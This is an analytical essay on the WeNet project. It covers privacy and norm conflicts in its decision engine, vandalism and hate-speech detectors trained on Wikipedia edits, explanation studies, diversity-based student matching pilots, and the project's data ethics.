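Dave is in Barcelona and has a car, so he fits what Alice is looking for. His engine has this information but doesn't use it, because he has chosen not to share it. If he received the request and accepted, Alice could work out that he was in Barcelona. The engine therefore ignores private data whenever using them could reveal something to others, so Dave isn't told about the game and Alice doesn't find out that he could have played.

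The 2020 version instead let the receiver's device check its owner's private location, on the grounds that the data never left the device. This overlooked what an acceptance reveals, but the 2021 solution seems too strict. Only Dave can see the notification, so Alice learns something only if he accepts. The engine could notify him, warn him that accepting would reveal his city and his car, and let him decide whether to share that for a game of padel.

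Treating hidden data as missing can also produce the wrong match. If Alice wanted to share a taxi and asked only people without a car, Dave's engine would treat him as having no car and notify him. A professional who hides their level can't reach Fiona, and won't find out why.

### When personal and community norms conflict

In the 2020 example, a community norm requires each device to display the help requests it receives. One member, Carol, has a private norm that hides requests from women. When a woman asks for someone to pick up her son from school, Carol's phone forwards the request to Carol's contacts without displaying it.

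Osman and colleagues propose that when community and individual norms conflict, community norms prevail for actions within the community and individual norms prevail for actions on a person's own device. If a community bans discrimination against women, a member cannot exclude them from an activity, but he can set his phone to ignore all their requests without the other members noticing. The researchers acknowledge this consequence in both papers.

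There is a good case for the rule. Nobody has to volunteer, so a member who doesn't want to help women could ignore their requests even without a filter. The community would have to inspect private norms to find such filters, and some people have good reasons for theirs. A survivor of domestic violence may not want to see requests from men, and shouldn't have to explain this to a moderator. Forwarding also limits the harm, because a woman's request can still reach Carol's friends.

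But a filter can block help that someone would have given. Carol might ignore most requests from women but make an exception for a child waiting at school, and her filter prevents that. The effect grows as more people filter. Suppose ten people could help, and each would accept one request in five. The chance that nobody accepts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If five of them filter out women, the chance that a woman finds nobody rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and neither she nor the community would know why.

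Other WeNet researchers made the subject of a request decisive. Helm, Michael and Schelenz (2021), in *Diversity by Design*, considered when people asking for help may limit who can answer, after students in a first pilot had asked sensitive questions about mental health. They divided requests into three areas:

| Area | Limiting who can answer |
|---|---|
| Leisure, sport and art | Possibly problematic, but not strictly unethical |
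| Economy, politics and education | Unethical |
| Religion, health and psychology | Imperative, to protect the person asking |

They were writing about people who send requests, but the distinction is also useful for people who receive them. Ignoring women who want to play padel is less serious than ignoring women who need help with an exam, but the conflict rule treats both the same. Treating them differently would be difficult because software would have to recognise what each request is about. Helm and colleagues had only a preliminary set of arguments and had not yet encoded them.

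A community could also keep filters private but monitor their effects by comparing how often men and women find a volunteer. A large gap would give members a reason to discuss the problem, though it wouldn't prove that filters were the cause or identify anyone who used them.

The conflict rule doesn't cover every case. In the 2020 example, the woman also attaches a norm to her request so that her ex-husband's phone won't display it. Her individual norm acts on another person's device and contradicts the community norm that requires phones to display requests. Her norm sensibly takes priority in the example, but that outcome doesn't follow from the conflict rule.

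Two community norms can also conflict. In the 2021 listing, one norm has the software send out new requests from members who have made fewer than five in a row. Another has it tell suspended members that they cannot make new requests. If a suspended member has made three in a row, both norms apply, so the software would send the request and also tell the member that they cannot make one. Adding "and the member is not suspended" to the first norm would fix this. Communities would need a general way to detect and resolve such conflicts, which both papers leave to future work.

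### Unfinished parts of the design

Osman and colleagues also leave open how a community decides on its rules. They mention collective agreement as one option but consider the question outside the scope of their paper. The software can control who may edit a community's norms, but it doesn't provide the discussion and voting in the roadmap's first stage, so a president with editing rights could write the norms alone. Helm argues that designers who are serious about diversity must make a platform participatory as well as adaptable, decentralised and transparent.

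The 2021 paper lists three formal properties of the system and gives only a proof sketch for each.

The first property is that the decision engine always stops. The sketch's argument is that a finite set of norms can have only finitely many consequences. This isn't true if norms can generate new numbers. For example, the norm "IF there is a reminder number n, THEN create reminder number n + 1" produces new consequences forever. The engine would always stop if the language prevented norms from creating new values this way.

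The second property is that nothing happens in a community without norms, because the engine acts only on the consequences of norms. This default is cautious, but it means a community has to write norms even for basic functions such as forwarding a message.

The third is reachability. If the norms require every engine to forward every message to all neighbours, and no other norm restricts this, a message can travel along a path of any length. This follows by induction, because the message reaches the first neighbour and, whenever it reaches one person on the path, it also reaches the next. But if two people are each other's neighbours, these norms make their engines send the same message back and forth forever, even if each engine finishes its own work every time. uHelp avoids such loops by keeping a list of the people a request has passed through.

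Osman and colleagues expected more privacy to reduce how far messages travel, and planned to study this with simulations. In 2021 they were still developing the decision engine as part of a platform that combined uHelp with iLog, a system that collects data from phone sensors. The padel example is a walk-through on paper with seven invented people, so it doesn't show how often real users would miss requests the way Dave did.

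## Tests on Wikipedia edits and with students, from 2021

The norms in the padel example depend on facts that software can look up, such as how many requests a member has made in a row. A norm against vandalism or hate speech is harder to apply, because the decision engine first has to recognise a violation, and communities disagree about what counts as one. Thiago Freitas dos Santos, then a doctoral student at IIIA, worked on this problem with Osman and Marco Schorlemmer. They wanted software that learns from examples what a community regards as a violation and keeps learning as members' views change.

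### Detecting vandalism

The researchers used 32,439 edits to Wikipedia articles, about 7% of which were vandalism. Their first classifier, from 2021, described each edit by 61 features, such as the number of swear words. A decision tree sorted the edits using yes-or-no tests on these features. Each end point of the tree had its own logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability of vandalism. A clustering step then picked out the features that had contributed most to the classification, so that the software could show people what was wrong with their edit.

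The classifier had a precision of 78.1% (the share of flagged edits that were vandalism) and a recall of 63.8% (the share of vandalism that it flagged). Among 1,000 edits, about 74 would be vandalism. The classifier would flag 60 edits, 47 correctly and 13 by mistake, and miss 27 acts of vandalism.

The vandalism labels came from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rather than from Wikipedia's own editors. The classifier therefore learned what outsiders think Wikipedia prohibits, which is awkward for research based on the idea that each community defines its own norms. An outsider can recognise a page full of swear words as vandalism, but may not know how Wikipedians feel about someone deleting a paragraph without explanation.

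### Keeping up with changing views

The 2021 classifier could not update itself. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2022), in *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection*, replaced it with a group of neural networks that continue training as new edits arrive. One version works in blocks:

1. The software collects 512 edits. On average, about 38 are vandalism and 474 are regular.
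2. It divides the regular edits into about 12 groups and combines each group with all the vandalism. Each network then trains on equal numbers of both. Without this step, a network could be right 93% of the time by calling every edit regular.
3. If members have changed the label of an edit, the software adds extra copies of it so that the networks give it more weight.
4. After training, the networks vote on new edits. The software discards the old block and starts collecting the next one.

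A second version trains on one edit at a time. The 2022 paper reports only recall, with separate figures for vandalism and regular edits, but one can convert these figures into counts using the share of vandalism in the data.

| Per 1,000 edits | Vandalism caught | Vandalism missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (2021) | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Networks, blocks of 512 (2022) | 67 | 7 | 95 |
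| Networks, one edit at a time (2022) | 64 | 10 | 65 |

With blocks, the networks correctly classified about 90% of both kinds of edit, but regular edits are so common that a 10% error rate on them produces more false alarms than there is vandalism. The networks catch 20 more acts of vandalism than the tree and wrongly flag 82 more regular edits. That may be acceptable if a moderator checks whatever the software flags, but it would be a bad basis for regimentation, because the software would reject 95 regular edits in every 1,000. Training on equal numbers also makes networks more likely to flag any edit, so some of the higher recall may come from a lower threshold rather than a better ability to tell vandalism from regular edits.

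To test whether the networks could adapt to a change of view, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues trained them on half of the data. In the other half, they relabelled 618 similar acts of vandalism, out of 1,197, as acceptable. The block version then accepted 87% of the relabelled edits and still caught 87% of the remaining vandalism. The version that trained on single edits accepted 93% but caught only 78%, because it tended to label everything as regular. The block version has the same result and standard deviation for the relabelled edits as for all regular edits, so one of them may be a copying error.

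The relabelling also halved the number of edits labelled as vandalism, to about 36 in 1,000. At the published rates, the block version would catch 31 of these and raise about 125 false alarms, so four out of five flagged edits would be harmless.

Some real members would also keep reporting edits that others had come to accept, whereas in the simulation everyone changed their mind about the same edits at once. The researchers acknowledge that their test assumes consistent feedback, and planned to collect real feedback later.

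### Borrowing examples from other communities

A new community has few examples of violations for software to learn from. In *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation* (2023), Freitas dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues tried to solve this by training first on other communities' data. They used DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large amount of text. They left the model unchanged and inserted small networks called adapters between its layers. An adapter usually has about 3% as many parameters as the full model. Each type of violation has its own adapter, so when a community identifies a new type, the software can add an adapter without retraining the others.

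The test used 639 Wikipedia edits containing hate speech. One author acted as the community and sorted the edits into six classes, which could overlap. The outside examples came from software engineers' chats on Slack, abusive messages to chatbots, and a collection of hate speech that people and models had generated for research. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

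| Class | Wikipedia edits | Outside data only | Wikipedia data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 233 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Insults and ableism | 212 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Swearing | 126 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Attacks on LGBTQIA+ people | 109 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Misogyny | 56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Racism | 32 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Outside data helped most with misogyny, and the gain is larger than it looks. The scores appear to average how well the model recognises a class and how well it rules the class out. If so, a model that never labelled anything as misogyny would still score 0.48, which means that the model trained only on the Wikipedia examples had learned almost nothing about misogyny.

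The result for racism is less certain. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues report a p-value of 0.084 for the F1 score for racism, above their threshold of 0.05. They still describe the improvements from adding outside data as significant except for sexual harassment and the precision for racism. With 32 racist edits, chance could explain the difference in F1 score.

The researchers also wanted to see which words each community treats as signs of a violation. They used Integrated Gradients, a method that compares a sentence with an empty baseline. It moves from the baseline to the sentence in small steps and measures how sensitive the model's output is to each word along the way:

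relevance of a word = (word − baseline) × average gradient along the path

The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the output changes when those numbers change slightly. Adding up a word's relevance across all sentences gives its overall importance in a community. After training on the Slack data, for example, the model treated "gay" and "sex" as signs of swearing. Training on Wikipedia edits corrected this, but also made the model treat "gay" as a stronger sign of an attack on LGBTQIA+ people.

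That could be a problem in a real community, where the software might flag a member just for mentioning being gay. The test could not reveal this because all 639 edits were hate speech. It measured how well the model distinguishes kinds of hate speech, but a community would first need to find hate speech among ordinary messages.

### Do explanations change people's minds?

In *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (2024), Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer tested these explanations on 114 paid participants from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. For each of 20 sentences, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was racist or misogynistic, then rated it again with an explanation shown. One group saw the relevant words highlighted in the sentence, another saw a list of the most relevant words in the whole data set,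 and a third saw both.

None of the explanations significantly changed the ratings. The researchers had chosen groups of 38 to detect a large effect, so they could have missed smaller differences between the layouts. People may also stick to an answer they have just given. The explanations did prompt some participants to point out where they disagreed with the model.

This combination suits a system meant to learn from its members. If the explanations had persuaded people to agree with the model, their feedback would have taught it little. The participants were not a community, though, since they had no shared norms to defend and no reason to return. Freitas dos Santos's doctoral thesis, *A Multi-Scenario Approach to Continuously Learn and Understand the Evolution* (2024), brings this line of work together.

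### Matching students by diversity

WeNet's student trials tested a different part of the design, the choice of who receives a request. Students used a chat app to ask others at their university questions. Helm and colleagues describe an early version, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, in which students chose between people who were "similar" and people who were "different". *Leveraging Diversity in Online Interactions* (Osman, Rosell i Gui and Sierra, 2023) reports on later pilots in which students had more control. The last round had 105 users at the London School of Economics (LSE), 51 at Aalborg University in Denmark and 115 at the National University of Mongolia.

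These pilots used four dimensions of diversity: interests, beliefs and values, social closeness, and physical distance. On each one, the person asking could look for people who were similar or close to them, or different or distant. For example, a student who wants to join a climbing club might look for someone nearby with similar interests but outside their usual circle.

Students could not filter by gender or nationality, because the researchers were concerned about bias. In the 2020 design, someone could choose to ask only female friends about a break-up. The restriction reduces discrimination but doesn't rule it out, since a filter for similar beliefs could exclude people of another religion.

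The app always sent each question to five people and diversified the final list by gender. Diversifying by gender could put students off asking about personal matters. A woman with a question about contraception, for example, might not want men among the five recipients. Helm and colleagues consider it imperative to limit the recipients in some areas, including health. Students could ask sensitive questions anonymously, which protects their identity but doesn't change who answers.

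Each university combined the dimensions in its own way. LSE gave them different weights, while Aalborg and Mongolia considered some dimensions before others. Suppose Lena scores 0.9 for interests and 0.2 for distance, and Omar scores 0.6 and 0.8. Omar ranks higher with equal weights, by 0.70 to 0.55, but Lena ranks higher if interests come first. The universities also disagreed about social closeness, which can mean that two people have interacted before or that they move in similar academic circles.

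Such differences are easier to handle when the rules are separate from the rest of the software. After the deadline for finishing the app, the researchers could still change how it behaved by editing its if-then norms. If five recipients were too few, for example, they could change the number without releasing a new version. This is an advantage for anyone running a community, but the research team made these changes. Students chose settings for their own questions, but the pilots didn't test whether they could write or agree on norms together.

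### What the match scores leave out

Osman and colleagues measured how well the selected people met each question's requirements. They found that good matches were easier to make in larger communities. An exit survey showed that students were satisfied with the diversity dimensions, but interest in using them was limited. The researchers concluded that the value of diversity depends on the context, which is plausible because it matters little who answers a simple question, such as when the library closes.

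The finding about size is almost mathematically certain. If one student in ten fits a request, about five students at Aalborg and 11 in Mongolia are suitable. The software has to select five, so it would have to take all the suitable students at Aalborg but could choose among them in Mongolia.

A high match score also does not measure whether anyone helped. The software could find five people who meet every requirement but never reply, and someone who matches poorly might give an excellent answer. The scores confirm that the norms selected the intended kind of people. The researchers report no comparison with another approach, so their results don't show whether selecting people this way improved the help.

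A simple experiment could have provided one. For half of the questions, chosen at random, the app could have ignored the diversity settings and picked any five students. The researchers could then have compared how many questions received an answer, how quickly, and how the people asking rated the answers. A similar experiment would help in choosing the number of recipients, which they also considered an open question. If each recipient has a 30% chance of replying, 17% of questions go unanswered with five recipients and 3% with ten, but everyone gets twice as many messages with ten.

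The students may not have been typical either. *The Theory, Practice, and Ethical Challenges of Designing a Diversity-Aware Platform* (Schelenz, Bison and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to recruit app users from students who had already kept a time diary and run a sensor app for at least two weeks. Students who did that were probably more patient with research software than most people. The paper also raises but does not answer the questions of how to measure the advantages of a diversity-aware platform over earlier designs and who should define success.

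### The 2025 overview

*Towards Open Diversity-Aware Social Interactions* (Michael, Bison and colleagues, 2025) reviews four years of pilots with thousands of students. Some pilots only collected data on students' characteristics and habits, and others tested the app. Students liked being able to reach people in other departments and from other cultures, and many were curious or wanted to make social connections. They welcomed anonymity and the absence of photographs. Students found giving advice slightly more satisfying than receiving it, which is encouraging for a system that depends on volunteers.

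The overview is more positive about diversity than the 2023 paper. It reports that in exit surveys and focus groups, "many users actively sought to capitalize on diversity". Both accounts could be true, since many users could still be a minority, but neither gives a proportion. Counting how often students changed the diversity settings would be more informative than asking them whether they valued the option.

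Michael and colleagues also argue that diversity is worth pursuing for what it achieves, such as inclusion, and not for its own sake. Schelenz and colleagues had described it as both an end and a means. The newer position is easier to defend when diversity puts someone at risk, but it makes the missing comparison more important, because a project that values diversity for its effects needs evidence of them.

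### The project's criticism of its own profiles

Software has to describe people in categories to match them by diversity. Schelenz and colleagues acknowledge that this can misrepresent the people it is supposed to include. Some transgender people, for example, reject any gender label. The researchers proposed describing people mainly by what they do, know and own. But categories for activities can also be too broad or too narrow. "Walking" includes nearly everyone, while "walking with shoes on" excludes people who go barefoot. Software that learns from common patterns may also overlook what only a few people do.

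Common habits can be harmful, too. If many students binge drink, software might treat drinking as a shared interest and use it to bring people together. The designers said that they or the community may have to set limits on diversity, and that these limits should be transparent. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which habits are harmful, and students may disagree with the designers.

Helm and colleagues asked whether building ethics into software is a contradiction, since moral judgement depends on context and code needs general rules. They replied that designers build values into technology anyway, so it is better to do so deliberately and openly. Openness lets users see those values and object to them, but this only helps if users can change the rules.

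Collecting the data raises other concerns. In a preliminary study in Mexico, 84 students reported their meals while an app recorded data from their phones' sensors. Software could use these data to infer with 84% accuracy whether a student was eating alone or with others, which few people would expect their phone to reveal. In the app pilots, the designers collected only location data from sensors, required approval from local ethics committees and followed European data protection law at every site.

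European rules don't determine who benefits from data collected in Mexico, India, Paraguay or Mongolia. Critics call it "data colonialism" when institutions in richer countries extract data from people elsewhere and keep most of the benefit. The project took up this criticism itself. CORDIS lists *Leveraging or exploiting?*, a 2022 conference paper by Helm, Amalia de Götzen and colleagues on data colonialism and ethnocentrism in building the platform.

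Michael and colleagues found that models for recognising activities or moods did not transfer easily from one country to another. Software trained only on data from Europeans would therefore work less well for everyone else, which is a good reason to collect data in many countries. The designers also involved local researchers and let students influence the topics. The Mexican study was about food because students there had named eating habits as a problem. Schelenz and colleagues suggested going further and letting the online community manage its data as a commons, so that students would have a say in how others use the data after a study ends.

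Schelenz and colleagues point out that participation also has limits, because students with children, jobs or health problems have less time for workshops. People outside universities may face greater obstacles. In 2022, project researchers spoke with 14 Afghan refugee women in Germany, who found the app's registration and commands too complicated. In Cyprus, both Greek and Turkish Cypriots were interested in a version with automatic translation, but the researchers warned that a mistranslation could offend the recipient.
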